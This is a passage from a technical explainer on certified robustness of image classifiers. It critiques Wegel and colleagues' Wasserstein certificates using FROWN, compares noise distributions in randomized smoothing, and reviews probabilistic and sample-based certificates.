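| (0, 0, 1) | (0.2, −0.2, 0.3) | −0.4 | none, wrong class |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | about (0.2, 0.467, 0.3) | 0.267 | 0.133 |

The first radius is twice the exact one. Wegel and colleagues' printed index rule for A seems to contain this error, but it is probably a misprint, because their next lemma relies on every column summing to zero.

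Comparing R + Aδμ with μ before certification catches both kinds of error. Comparing the scores of the original and rewritten networks is a weaker test, because a network that ignores the middle pixel, such as g, would give the correct score even with the faulty matrix. Neither test detects clipping, which changes the region around the flow but may leave the flow itself unchanged.

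## The MNIST experiment with six reference distributions

Wegel and colleagues certified 100 MNIST images with each of six reference distributions. The average radius hardly changed, but the radii of individual images did, and keeping the largest of the six for each image gave much better certificates. Since R cancels out of the verifier's bounds in exact arithmetic, something else probably varied between the six runs, and whether the largest radius is a valid certificate depends on what it was.

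### The setup

The network had three fully connected layers and an accuracy of around 98% on the MNIST test set. The verifier was FROWN, which is incomplete. The six references came in three pairs:

- R₁ and R₂ were random images. Each pixel had a random value between 0 and 1, divided by the sum over all pixels.
- R₃ and R₄ had all their brightness on one randomly chosen pixel.
- R₅ and R₆ were images from MNIST.

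These references lead to very different flows. A random image has brightness across the whole grid, so a flow from it to a digit has to clear the border, which is black in digit images. A flow from a single pixel has to spread brightness to every part of the digit. Two digits already overlap, so the flow between them is usually shorter. If the length or shape of a flow affected the verifier's results, those results should have differed across the three pairs.

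Wegel and colleagues don't state the width of the layers, how they trained the network or which settings they used for FROWN. Lyu and colleagues released code for FROWN that includes a three-layer MNIST network with 100 neurons per layer, which may or may not be the network in the experiment. Their instructions list the linear programming methods as still to come, so the released code had no ready way to add the pixel constraints. This is another reason to think the experiment used the plain ball.

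### What they found

The six averages were close together, and so were the six distributions of radii over the 100 images. For individual images, Wegel and colleagues report "significant differences" between references. They conclude that no reference is best overall but that each image has its own best reference. Their recommendation is to sample several references, either at random or from the data set, and to keep the largest radius for each image:

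cert(x) = max over the sampled references R of cert_R(x)

They write that this improves the certificates "substantially". A figure plots the radii for each image, with a line for the largest of the six, but no table lists the values. They report no statistical test, so "substantially" here only means by a large amount.

Wegel and colleagues also don't report running the same reference twice as a control, so we can't tell how much the radii would have varied without a change of reference. Random variation alone would give each image a best reference, because one of the six runs always has the largest radius.

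### Random rival classes would produce this pattern

A verifier like FROWN bounds the margin against one rival class at a time. Lyu and colleagues give formulas for a targeted radius, which covers one rival class, and an untargeted radius, which covers all of them. For MNIST, the untargeted radius is the smallest of the nine targeted radii.

The instructions for FROWN's code describe a script that computes targeted radii. According to Lyu and colleagues, the script samples images and their target classes at random. This is reasonable for their purpose of comparing the average radii of different verifiers. But if Wegel and colleagues used the script without changing this, each reference distribution was tested with a new random target class for every image.

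A made-up example shows what would happen. Suppose that for every image, FROWN certifies a radius of 0.01 against the nearest rival, 0.02 against the next, and so on up to 0.09 against the ninth. The certified radius of every image is then 0.01. If each run instead picks one rival at random for each of 100 images, we get the following:

- A run's average is usually between 0.045 and 0.055.
- Two runs differ by about 0.03 on a typical image.
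- The largest of six radii is 0.082 on average, which is 63% above the average of a single run and eight times the certified radius.

This matches all three findings. The averages are similar because the random choices even out over 100 images. Individual images differ because some rivals are much farther away than others. The maximum is larger because it tends to come from a distant rival.

Choosing the images at random would have a similar effect. If each run drew its own 100 images, the 17th radius in each run would belong to a different image, and taking the maximum would assign one image's radius to another image. Lyu and colleagues attribute some odd results in their paper to "statistical fluctuations caused by random sample selections".

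It is a conjecture that random rivals or images caused the differences. Wegel and colleagues don't say how they chose the rivals, and they may have adapted the script or written their own. They knew that a certificate has to cover every wrong class, since their formula for linear classifiers takes the minimum over all of them. Still, random rivals explain the results better than the other possible causes.

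### Other possible causes

FROWN's search for slopes could also vary between runs if it starts at random or stops early, but this variation is probably small in a network with three layers. In Lyu and colleagues' comparison with CROWN, the search added at most 9% to the average L1 radius for networks with four or five layers, though the gain on a single image could be larger. If the slope search was the cause, the maximum is still valid, but the improvement would come from running the search six times, and six runs with one reference would do just as well.

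The tolerance of the binary search is another possible explanation, but a coarse search can't by itself make references differ. With the same bounds and starting radius, it tests the same radii and stops at the same one. A rounding error can change the answer only if the bound is almost exactly zero at a tested radius, which should be rare. The example commands from Lyu and colleagues use a starting radius of 0.2 and an accuracy setting of 0.01. If this setting is an absolute tolerance, it could be coarse for normalised images. An average MNIST digit has a total brightness of about 100, so an L1 radius of 4, typical of their MNIST results, becomes roughly 0.04 after normalisation.

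Inexact flows would affect some references more than others. Wegel and colleagues leave the choice of transport solver open, and a solver that stops early may return a plan that produces a slightly wrong image. But R₃ and R₄ each allow only one transport plan. If the solver were the problem, they should agree on every image.

Clipping the flow coordinates can also make the radii differ, as shown earlier, but it would probably change the averages too. Clipping would exclude every digit's flow if the reference pixel were in the bottom right corner and no digit's flow if it were in the top left, so two randomly placed pixels would be unlikely to give similar distributions of radii.

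The same argument counts against a serious coding error, though a subtler one remains possible. Besides the probable misprint in the matrix A, the printed procedure for constructing flows seems to add vertical moves to the horizontal coordinates. A program that followed it literally would shift brightness one step to the right in each of three rows instead of moving it three rows down. The resulting arrays would be badly distorted, and the distortion would depend heavily on the reference, so the six distributions would hardly look alike.

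### When the largest radius is valid

The largest of several radii is a valid certificate if each is sound for the same network, image and distance, and covers every wrong class. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives the underlying condition that a relaxation certifies a network if it proves that the correct class's margin over every wrong class is positive.

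With targeted radii, the order of the two steps matters. Suppose an image has only two rival classes, B and C, and two runs of a verifier give these results:

| | Radius against B | Radius against C | Valid for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Run 2 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Larger of the two | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The rule from Wegel and colleagues takes the smallest radius in each run and then the larger of the results, which gives 0.12. Taking the larger radius for each rival class and then the smallest of these gives 0.18. This radius is also valid, since run 2 rules out class B up to 0.18 and run 1 rules out class C up to 0.20. This method never gives a smaller radius than the original rule.

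But if run 1 tests only class C and run 2 tests only class B, the maximum is 0.20. The network might switch to class B at 0.19, so 0.20 isn't a certified radius. Taking the smallest radius isn't enough either when the rivals are random. With nine rivals, six random draws miss the nearest one with a probability of (8/9)⁶, or about 49%, so the verifier has to test all nine.

If the six runs did use random rivals, the maximum overstates robustness, and so does the comparison with Levine and Feizi's smoothed classifier, because the comparison uses these radii.

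The binary search also has to return a radius that it has verified. If it proves robustness at 0.04, fails at 0.05 and then stops, it can report 0.04 but not the midpoint, 0.045. Reporting the midpoint may cause only a small error in a single run, but taking the maximum of the six radii favours the runs in which the error is largest. The same applies to any other error that makes a radius too large.

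This matters most for probabilistic certificates. In randomized smoothing, the verifier estimates the vote over noisy copies from a finite sample, and an unlucky sample can make the certified radius too large. AIhub's *generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020) explains that such a certificate therefore holds only with high probability, and that certainty would require infinitely many samples.

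If each of six certificates has an error probability of at most 0.1%, the probability that at least one is false is at most 0.6%, even if the six samples are not independent. The largest radius may be the false one, so its error probability can be as high as 0.6%. To keep it at 0.1%, the analyst can allow each certificate only a sixth of that, or choose the best setting with one sample and compute the certificate with a new one. In the second case, only one error probability counts, because the choice doesn't depend on the sample used for the certificate.

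For deterministic certificates, the only drawback of taking the maximum is the extra computing time, but an analyst who wants a larger radius would do better to vary something that does affect the bound, such as the verifier or the starting slopes.

### A re-run that would settle the question

The experiment is small, and a repetition could separate most of the possible causes:

1. Fix the network, the 100 images and all random seeds. For each image, record the radii against all nine rivals and take the smallest.
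2. Run one reference several times, first with the same seeds and then with different ones. This is the missing control.
3. Run all six references with the same seeds, and add R = μ, which needs no transport plan. Before each run, check that R + Aδμ reproduces the image.
4. If the radii still differ, compare the ranges of the neurons layer by layer. The first layer in which they differ by more than rounding shows where the problem starts.
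5. On a few images, run a complete verifier on the plain ball.

If random rivals explain the original results, the differences should disappear in the third step. To confirm this, the analyst can restore the random rivals and run a single reference six times. The radii should then vary about as much as they did between the six references. If the slope search is responsible, changing its seed in the second step should also change the radii, but none should exceed the complete verifier's result.

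The complete verifier finds the largest radius that any sound method can certify on the plain ball. If FROWN returns a radius that is larger by more than the search tolerance, there must be a mistake somewhere. A very small excess proves nothing, because the complete verifier has its own tolerance and rounding errors. It may be too slow to run on all 100 images, but one clear violation would be enough to show a mistake.

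Testing with an attack takes less computation, though it can only expose false certificates. Wegel and colleagues could have compared the distances they obtained from their own attack with the largest of the six radii for every image, but they don't report doing so.

### Later work

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or another deterministic verifier for W1 balls around individual images. Wegel and colleagues, who released their paper as a preprint in 2021, called for large evaluations of their certification method and their attack, and for tests with verifiers other than FROWN. They also suggested combining their approach with existing certificates for geometric transformations to extend it to versions of the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances within each image and so ignores rotations.

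Much of the later research on neural networks and the Wasserstein distance addresses a different problem. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2023) and *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) use the distance to describe shifts in the whole data distribution. Their results concern a network's performance over many inputs, so they can't confirm or correct the radius for any of the 100 images.

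## The choice of noise distribution in randomized smoothing

Changing the noise distribution in randomized smoothing changes both the classifier and its certificate. Radii from different noise distributions therefore belong to different classifiers, and an analyst can't simply keep the largest one, the way they can with radii from different reference distributions.

### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing builds a smoothed classifier from an ordinary network, called the base classifier. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and runs the base classifier on every copy. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to assign to a noisy copy.

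Let p be the probability that the base classifier votes for the winning class. A program can only estimate p from a finite number of votes, so it uses a lower confidence bound. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (Liang, 2025) recommends exact bounds such as the Clopper–Pearson interval, because approximate ones can overstate robustness when the sample is small or the winning class's share of the votes is close to one. If all n votes agree, the exact bound is α^(1/n), where α is the permitted error probability. For 100,000 votes and α = 0.001, this is 0.99993.

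For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel, Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the decision is constant within the L2 radius

r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.95, the radius is 0.5 × 1.645 = 0.82. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, however robust the classifier is.

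The proof considers the worst base classifier with the same p. This classifier votes for the winning class on exactly the noisy copies whose likelihood falls by the largest factor when the input moves. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics finds this classifier by comparing the noise densities around the two inputs. If the worst classifier's share of votes for the winning class stays above one half, so does that of every other classifier with the same p.

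The argument uses nothing about the network except p, so it works for networks far too large for the verifiers in earlier sections. Although the votes are random, the certificate covers every input in the ball, unlike a guarantee about randomly drawn inputs.

### How the noise changes the decision

For example, a base classifier with a single input might predict class A between −1 and 1 and class B everywhere else. At x = 0, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 leaves 95.4% of the noisy copies of the input between −1 and 1, so the smoothed classifier predicts A with a certified radius of 0.845. With σ = 2, only 38.3% of the copies stay in that range, so the smoothed classifier predicts B with a certified radius of 0.60.

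Both certificates are correct, but they apply to two classifiers that classify the same input differently. Neither applies to the base classifier, whose exact radius at 0 is 1.

With more noise, a given p certifies a larger radius, but p itself falls. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this as a trade-off between a weak certificate and the loss of the information that distinguishes the classes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier gets right and certifies at a given radius, drops sharply if the base classifier was trained only on clean images. Researchers therefore usually train it with the same noise they use for certification.

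### Laplace noise on flows

Levine and Feizi add noise to the flow of brightness between neighbouring pixels instead of to the pixels themselves. For each pair of neighbours, their method independently draws an amount of brightness from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, and moves that amount between them. The base classifier then receives the resulting array.

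The proof represents the image x as the result of applying a flow δₓ to a uniform reference image u. The reference image cancels, as it did in CROWN's bounds, because Δ(u, δₓ + δ) = Δ(x, δ) for any noise flow δ. The program therefore only adds noise to x and needs no reference image or transport plan.

The radius follows from the shape of the Laplace density. If each coordinate has standard deviation σ, shifting the noise by an L1 distance ρ changes the density at any point by at most a factor of e^(√2ρ/σ). The winning class's probability can fall by at most this factor, and the combined probability of its rivals can rise by at most the same factor. The winner therefore stays ahead if

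p ≥ e^(2√2ρ/σ) (1 − p)

Solving for ρ gives (σ/(2√2)) ln(p/(1 − p)), which is a W1 radius when the ground distance counts steps between pixels. Dividing by √2 gives the radius for straight-line distance:

ρ₂ = (σ/4) ln(p/(1 − p))

With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.95, this is 0.0025 × ln 19, or about 0.0074. An attacker could move 0.74% of the image's brightness by one pixel without changing the decision.

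This bound is looser than it needs to be. It assumes that the winner loses as much as possible while its rivals gain as much as possible, but the two probabilities must add up to one. It is enough to keep the rivals' combined probability below one half, which requires (1 − p)e^(√2ρ/σ) < 1/2. The straight-line radius is then

(σ/2) ln(1/(2(1 − p)))

In the same example this is 0.0115, over 50% more from the same votes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, derive the corresponding L1 radius, which they credit to Teng and colleagues, and show that it is the best possible given only p. Levine and Feizi instead used an earlier result from differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's data can affect a published result. According to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), the first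 smoothing certificates of this kind were sound but loose.

### Why noise on flows works better than noise on pixels

To test whether flows help, Levine and Feizi also added Laplace noise directly to the pixels. This certifies an L1 radius, which they halved to get a W1 radius. They used 10,000 votes per image for each certificate, with 95% confidence. The radii below are medians over the MNIST test images, and a radius counts only if the classification is correct:

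| σ | Flows: accuracy | Flows: median radius | Pixels: accuracy | Pixels: median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98.71% | 0.0101 | 98.87% | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 97.98% | 0.0132 | 97.44% | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 93.99% | 0.0095 | 91.11% | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 74.22% | 0 | 61.44% | 0 |

At σ = 0.01, the median radius is 2.5 times larger with noise on flows. If each method uses its best noise level, the ratio is 2.1.

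The formulas account for a factor of only √2, or about 1.4, and the rest comes from the votes. The radii at σ = 0.01 imply that the lower bound on p for the median image was about 99.5% with noise on flows and 95.3% with noise on pixels.

Levine and Feizi explain this by looking at the total brightness of a patch of k × k pixels, which might show whether part of a digit passes through it. Independent noise on the pixels adds k² random amounts to this total, so its variance is k²σ². Noise on flows inside the patch only moves brightness between its pixels. Only the 4k flows across the boundary change the total, so its variance is 4kσ². For a 14 × 14 patch, the variances are 196σ² and 56σ².

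The two variances are equal at k = 4. For smaller patches, noise on flows gives the larger variance, which is four times as large for a single pixel. At σ = 0.01, noise on flows changes each interior pixel by a standard deviation of 0.02, about twice the brightness of a white pixel in an average normalised MNIST digit. The base classifier still classified 94.95% of images correctly, compared with 89.32% for noise on pixels. It probably relied on larger regions, where the noise mostly cancels.

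The number of votes also limited some radii. With 10,000 unanimous votes, the lower bound on p is 0.9997, and the largest possible radius is 2.03σ. At σ = 0.005 this is 0.0101, which equals the median in the table. So for at least half of the images, every vote must have gone to the correct class, and more votes would have produced a larger radius.

### Colour images and attacks

The radii for CIFAR-10 are much smaller. The largest median radius was 0.000223, with σ = 0.0002, and the accuracy was 77.57%. With σ = 0.00005, the accuracy rose to 87.01% and the median radius fell to 0.000101, which is again the most that 10,000 votes can certify at that σ.

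The best MNIST radius is about 59 times larger than the best CIFAR-10 radius. Part of the difference probably comes from normalisation. A CIFAR-10 image's brightness is divided among 3,072 values, which average about 0.0003, so a change that is small compared with a white MNIST pixel can be large compared with a typical CIFAR-10 value. Levine and Feizi also found that an unprotected CIFAR-10 network was much less robust to attacks than its MNIST counterpart.

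On MNIST, the median distance at which the attack by Wong and colleagues succeeded was about 100 times the median certified radius. Hu and colleagues later found a much stronger attack, so we can't use this gap to judge how loose the certificates are. Smoothed networks withstood Wong and colleagues' attack better than undefended networks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks trained on adversarial examples had no certificates, but they withstood it better than smoothed networks on CIFAR-10 and, for large changes, on MNIST.

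### The comparison with FROWN

Wegel and colleagues compared their FROWN certificates for a three-layer MNIST network with those of a smoothed classifier by Levine and Feizi. The FROWN radii were about four times as large. Wegel and colleagues don't claim that their guarantees are better in general, because FROWN's bounds get much worse with depth, while a smoothing certificate doesn't depend on depth.

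The two methods also certify different classifiers, since FROWN's radius applies to the network itself and the smoothing radius applies to a vote over the base classifier's predictions on noisy inputs. Wegel and colleagues matched their network's accuracy to the base classifier's, at around 98%, which suggests that they used the classifier with σ = 0.005. Its base accuracy was 97.94%, and the number of votes limited its median radius.

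The ground distance may account for part of the factor. Levine and Feizi report radii for straight-line distance, and Wegel and colleagues don't mention converting them to their own step-counting distance. If they didn't convert them, the factor on a common scale is about 2.8, and using the tighter Laplace formula at σ = 0.005 would reduce it to about 1.5. Choosing rival classes at random may also have inflated the FROWN radii. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that FROWN certifies larger radii than smoothing, even for this small network.

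### Which noise suits which distance

Levine and Feizi chose Laplace noise because a certificate for L1 already existed. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) asked which noise is best for each distance. For L1, they found that uniform noise, which draws each coordinate independently from between −λ and λ, did better than Laplace noise.

With uniform noise, the noisy copies of an input fill a cube with sides of length 2λ. Moving the input moves the cube, and the combined probability of the other classes can rise by at most the fraction of the new cube that lies outside the old one. For a move of L1 length r, this fraction is at most r/(2λ), whether one coordinate changes or many. If the top class has probability p at the original input, the prediction therefore stays the same as long as 1 − p + r/(2λ) < 1/2, which gives the radius λ(2p − 1).

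The advantage of uniform noise depends on the size of the majority. The table gives the L1 radius as a multiple of σ for three kinds of noise with the same standard deviation:

| Winning share p | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 1.56 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.999 | 1.73 | 3.09 | 4.39 |

Uniform noise is best for narrow majorities, and Laplace noise is best for nearly unanimous votes. The result for narrow majorities fits a theorem by Yang and colleagues that, for images the smoothed classifier only just gets right, the best noise has a density whose contours are shaped like a Wulff crystal. Physicists first studied this as the shape a crystal takes to minimise its surface energy. It is a cube for L1 and a ball for L2. For L∞ it is a rhombus in two dimensions and a complicated polytope in higher ones.

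In their experiments, Yang and colleagues trained classifiers at many noise levels and reported the best certified accuracy at each radius:

| L1 radius | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61% | 39% | 16% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70% | 59% | 43% | 18% |
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48% | 40% | 26% | 14% |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55% | 49% | 42% | 25% |

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs. A row can combine results from several classifiers, so a single classifier may not achieve all four percentages. The gain is largest at large radii, which require so much noise that majorities become narrow.

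Without an experiment, it isn't clear whether uniform noise would also help on flows. At σ = 0.01 the votes on MNIST were nearly unanimous, and for such votes the tight Laplace formula gives almost twice the radius of uniform noise. Uniform noise might still give a larger radius at a higher noise level, or the base classifier might handle one kind of noise better.

### Does anything beat Gaussian noise for L2?

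Zhang and colleagues argue that Gaussian noise is a poor choice in high dimensions because its length hardly varies. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, almost every noise vector has a length close to √3072 × σ ≈ 55σ, so almost no noisy copy is close to the original image. They multiplied the Gaussian density by a factor that favours shorter vectors. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 43% to 46% at an L2 radius of 0.5 and from 23% to 25% at a radius of 1.

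Yang and colleagues also tried several alternatives with spherical contours, but none did better than Gaussian noise. But they trained a classifier for each kind of noise, while Zhang and colleagues used networks that others had already trained with Gaussian noise. The extra parameter may have helped by matching the length of the noise more closely to what those networks could handle.

Later work supports the view that the shape makes little difference here. Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, replaced the square in the exponent of the Gaussian density with other powers, kept the average squared length of the noise fixed, and got almost identical certificates.

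Changing the noise can't stop L∞ certificates from shrinking as the number of input values, d, grows. An L2 ball of radius r contains an L∞ ball of radius r/√d. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so an L2 radius of 1 guarantees an L∞ radius of only 0.0026, less than one step on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Yang and colleagues prove that no noise distribution can improve on this dependence on d if the method uses only p and the smoothed classifier can still tell inputs apart.

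The theorem still allows constant-factor improvements. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues raised certified accuracy at an L∞ radius of 8/255 from 25% to 32% with noise designed for L∞ distance. On ImageNet, neither their method nor the Gaussian baseline gave useful L∞ certificates.

### A second noise distribution that changes only the proof

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gets around this limit by measuring, in addition to p, how often the base classifier predicts the winning class under a second noise distribution. The certificate is then computed for the worst classifier that matches both shares. The smoothed classifier still uses only the original noise, so the second distribution affects the tightness of the certificate but doesn't change the prediction.

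In the earlier example with class A between −1 and 1, the certified radius for σ = 0.5 was 0.845. Suppose the second distribution is uniform between −1 and 1. All of its votes go to A, so A must cover this whole range. Under the original noise, the range contains 95.4% of the copies, which is the entire vote for A, so A can't extend any farther. We now know the base classifier's regions and can compute the smoothed classifier's exact radius, which is very close to 1.

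Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that a suitable second distribution always exists for two classes, but finding it requires knowing where the network chooses each class. In practice they use the original noise cut off at a maximum length. With a version of Gaussian noise that favours shorter vectors, their method certifies an L2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d for large enough d, provided the base classifier makes essentially no mistakes on Gaussian noise vectors up to a certain length. For an ImageNet input the bound would be about 7.8σ, before any allowance for sampling error.

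Real networks satisfy this condition only for some images. In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the certified radii were nonetheless consistently larger than those of earlier methods. Shu and colleagues also varied the exponent in this setting, where it did make a difference, and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 6.4%. Smaller exponents gave tighter bounds when the condition held, and larger ones worked better when it didn't.

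Since the smoothed classifier stays the same, an analyst could try several second distributions and keep the largest radius, as long as the total error probability accounts for all of them.

### Noise that varies between inputs or pixels

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise, to clean each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier votes on it. The proof needs no changes because it treats the two networks together as the base classifier. The analyst can then change the noise level without retraining the classifier, provided the denoiser can handle the new level.

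The same paper aims to replace the single noise level that methods normally use for all inputs with one that varies between inputs. A valid certificate must then also limit how much the noise level can change nearby. In the one-input example, a method that uses σ = 0.5 at x = 0 and σ = 2 at x = 0.1 chooses A at the first point and B at the second, even though the ordinary formula certifies a radius of 0.845 around the first. Varying the noise level alone can't overcome the limit for L∞, because the theorem by Yang and colleagues already covers noise that varies between inputs.

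*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) instead extends smoothing to noise that varies by direction. With Gaussian noise, dividing each pixel by its own standard deviation reduces the problem to the ordinary one, so the certified region becomes an ellipsoid. For two pixels with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1 and a winning share of 0.95, the region extends 0.82 along the first pixel's axis and 1.64 along the second's. The largest L2 ball inside it has a radius of 0.82, the same as with σ = 0.5 on both pixels. The ellipse has twice the area of that ball, so the uneven noise looks better if a paper reports the size of the region, but not if it reports the radius.

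## Certificates that hold for an assumed distribution of inputs

An ordinary certificate covers every input in a set, however improbable. A probabilistic certificate assumes that inputs follow a stated distribution and bounds the probability of a wrong decision. A distributional certificate bounds a network's accuracy on every data distribution close to a nominal one. The last two kinds are defined relative to a specific distribution, so changing that distribution changes the claim, even for the same network.

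### The violation probability

*ProCerDCL*, the method for checking compiled networks, certifies a bound on the violation probability

p = P(X violates the property), where X follows the distribution D

For robustness, X is a noisy copy of an input, and a violation occurs when the network classifies X differently from the original. The certificate states that p is at most some threshold θ, such as 1%.

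The earlier network with margin g(x) = 1 − |x| shows how much D matters. Suppose noise moves the input from 0 to somewhere between −1.25 and 1.25. The decision changes wherever |x| is at least 1, so no ordinary certificate can cover this interval. But the violation probability depends on how the noise is spread over it:

| Noise between −1.25 and 1.25 | Violation probability |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 20% |
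| Gaussian with σ = 0.5, cut off at the ends | 3.3% |
| Gaussian with σ = 0.25, cut off at the ends | 0.006% |
| Always −1.2 or 1.2, with equal probability | 100% |

Under uniform noise, the inputs that fail cover 0.5 of a total length of 2.5, so the failure probability is 20%. A Gaussian with σ = 0.5 has 4.55% of its probability beyond ±1 and 1.24% beyond ±1.25. Truncating it at ±1.25 leaves 3.31% out of 98.76%, or a failure probability of 3.3%. With a threshold of 5%, the analyst could certify the network for the full or truncated Gaussian but not for uniform noise.

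In *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, Anderson and Sojoudi (2020) describe the same trade-off in terms of the margin. Their probabilistic robustness level is the highest value that the margin reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − θ. For θ = 5%, this level is −0.19 under uniform noise and 0.07 under the Gaussian with σ = 0.5. As θ falls to zero, both levels fall to −0.25, the lowest margin on the interval, and they are equal only when the analyst tolerates no failures.

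### Turning linear bounds into probabilities

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) starts from CROWN's linear lower bound w·x + c on the margin. CROWN minimises this bound over the ball, while PROVEN computes the probability that it is positive under the stated noise. Because the margin is never smaller than the bound, it is positive with at least this probability.

For independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the linear function has a normal distribution. If its value at the original input is m, it is positive with probability

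Φ(m / (σ‖w‖₂))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w. Gaussian noise can leave the ball, where the linear bound may not hold, so a valid certificate must subtract the probability that this happens.

The extra calculation takes almost no time, because CROWN has already computed w and c. Weng and colleagues report radii up to 78.9% larger than the worst-case radii for small networks and up to 32.8% larger for large ones. The 99.99% confidence they report for these results is a probability over the noise, so one noisy input in 10,000 may still fail.

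The certified radius can be larger than the worst-case radius because independent errors in different pixels partly cancel. In a linear classifier whose margin gives all 784 pixels weights of the same size, the worst noise pushes every pixel in the harmful direction, which independent uniform noise almost never does. If one failure in 10,000 is acceptable, the permitted noise range per pixel is about 13 times the worst-case radius.

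Deep networks gain much less, probably because the linear bound must hold over the whole ball and gets looser as the ball grows. For g on the interval from −1.25 to 1.25, the relaxation gives a constant lower bound of −0.25. PROVEN would therefore certify a success probability of zero, although 80% of uniform noise leaves the decision unchanged.

### Certifying from samples

Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, avoid relaxations altogether. They draw N independent noisy inputs, run the network on each and take the smallest margin. If it isn't negative, they certify that the violation probability is at most θ. The certificate is false with probability at most α if

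N ≥ (2/θ)(ln(1/α) + 1)

For θ = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, this requires about 25,000 samples. The number doesn't depend on the size of the network or the shape of the distribution, as long as a program can draw independent samples from it.

A simpler argument shows that fewer samples are enough. If the violation probability were above θ, the probability that all N samples pass would be below (1 − θ)^N. This bound falls to 0.00001 at about 11,500 samples, roughly half the number the published formula requires. Much smaller samples provide little evidence. *ProCerDCL* notes that a network that fails on 1% of inputs would still have a 37% chance of passing 100 random tests.

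Anderson and Sojoudi compared their method with PROVEN on MNIST networks, using uniform noise within an L∞ ball. For ReLU networks, their certified radii were about 7 to 44 times as large as PROVEN's, with the greatest difference on large and deep networks. The two methods gave much closer results on linear classifiers, where PROVEN's linear bound is exact. This suggests that most of PROVEN's looseness comes from its relaxation rather than its probability calculation.

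The sampling method's larger radii come with a weaker guarantee, since an unlucky sample can produce a false certificate. PROVEN's bound on the probability has no sampling error in exact arithmetic. Both sets of radii cover only one randomly chosen rival class per image. The sampling method could cover all rivals without extra runs of the network, because each run computes every class's score. PROVEN would have to add up the failure bounds for all nine rivals.

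Searching for the largest radius adds another source of error, because each tested radius defines a new distribution and needs new samples, and every test can go wrong. *ProCerDCL* allows an error probability of 1% per test and up to 22 to 32 tests per search, so the guarantee for a whole search has only 68–78% confidence. Dividing the 1% among the tests restores 99% confidence for the search. This took about 1.5 times as many samples and changed the radii by less than 1%.

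Unlike an ordinary certificate, a probabilistic certificate for a large ball doesn't cover the smaller balls inside it. *ProCerDCL* gives a one-dimensional example in which the decision changes only where |x| is between 1 and 2. Uniform noise between −2 and 2 then causes a failure half the time, but uniform noise between −20 and 20 does so only 5% of the time. With a failure threshold of 10%, an analyst could certify a radius of 20 but not a radius of 2.

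### What happened when the distribution changed

*ProCerDCL* limits each verdict to the distribution named with it, and its experiments include several changes of distribution:

- **Keeping pixels within their permitted range.** The standard experiments let noise push pixels outside this range. Clamping them to the range made the certified radii for a small MNIST network 1.55 times larger. A black background pixel can't get any darker, so clamping cancels half of the noise there.
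- **Halving the radius.** One test compared a compiled CIFAR-10 network with the original, allowing them to disagree on one noisy input in 10,000. The method certified only one of 50 images at the full radius but all 50 at half of it. The average number of samples per image also fell, from about two million to 130,000.
- **Replacing test images with noisy copies.** A compiler bug changed 0.52% of a network's predictions on ordinary MNIST test images but 6.5% on noisy copies. Another bug changed 17% of predictions on noisy copies overall, but between 0% and 99% for individual images.

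These results show that ordinary decisions about the sampling program, such as whether to clamp pixels, can matter a lot. *ProCerDCL* doesn't compare uniform with Gaussian noise, so the results leave open how much the shape of the noise matters for a real network.

In high dimensions, uniform noise in a ball also provides little information about inputs near the centre. For 784 pixels and an L2 ball, only about 0.04% of the samples are closer to the centre than 99% of the radius. The certificate therefore mostly concerns random directions at almost the full distance, and harmful directions are rare among them. *ProCerDCL* gives this as one reason why its radii are often several times the distance at which an attack succeeds.

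As with smoothing noise, an analyst who tries several distributions can't use the largest radius as a certificate for all of them, and must draw fresh samples if they choose one after seeing the results.

### Moving probability between images

Distributional certificates also use the Wasserstein distance, but in a W1 ball around a data distribution, probability moves between whole images instead of brightness between pixels. The ground distance measures how different two images are. A W1 distance of 0.1 between two data distributions means that 0.1 is the smallest average distance images must move to turn one distribution into the other. Some images may move much farther while others don't move at all.

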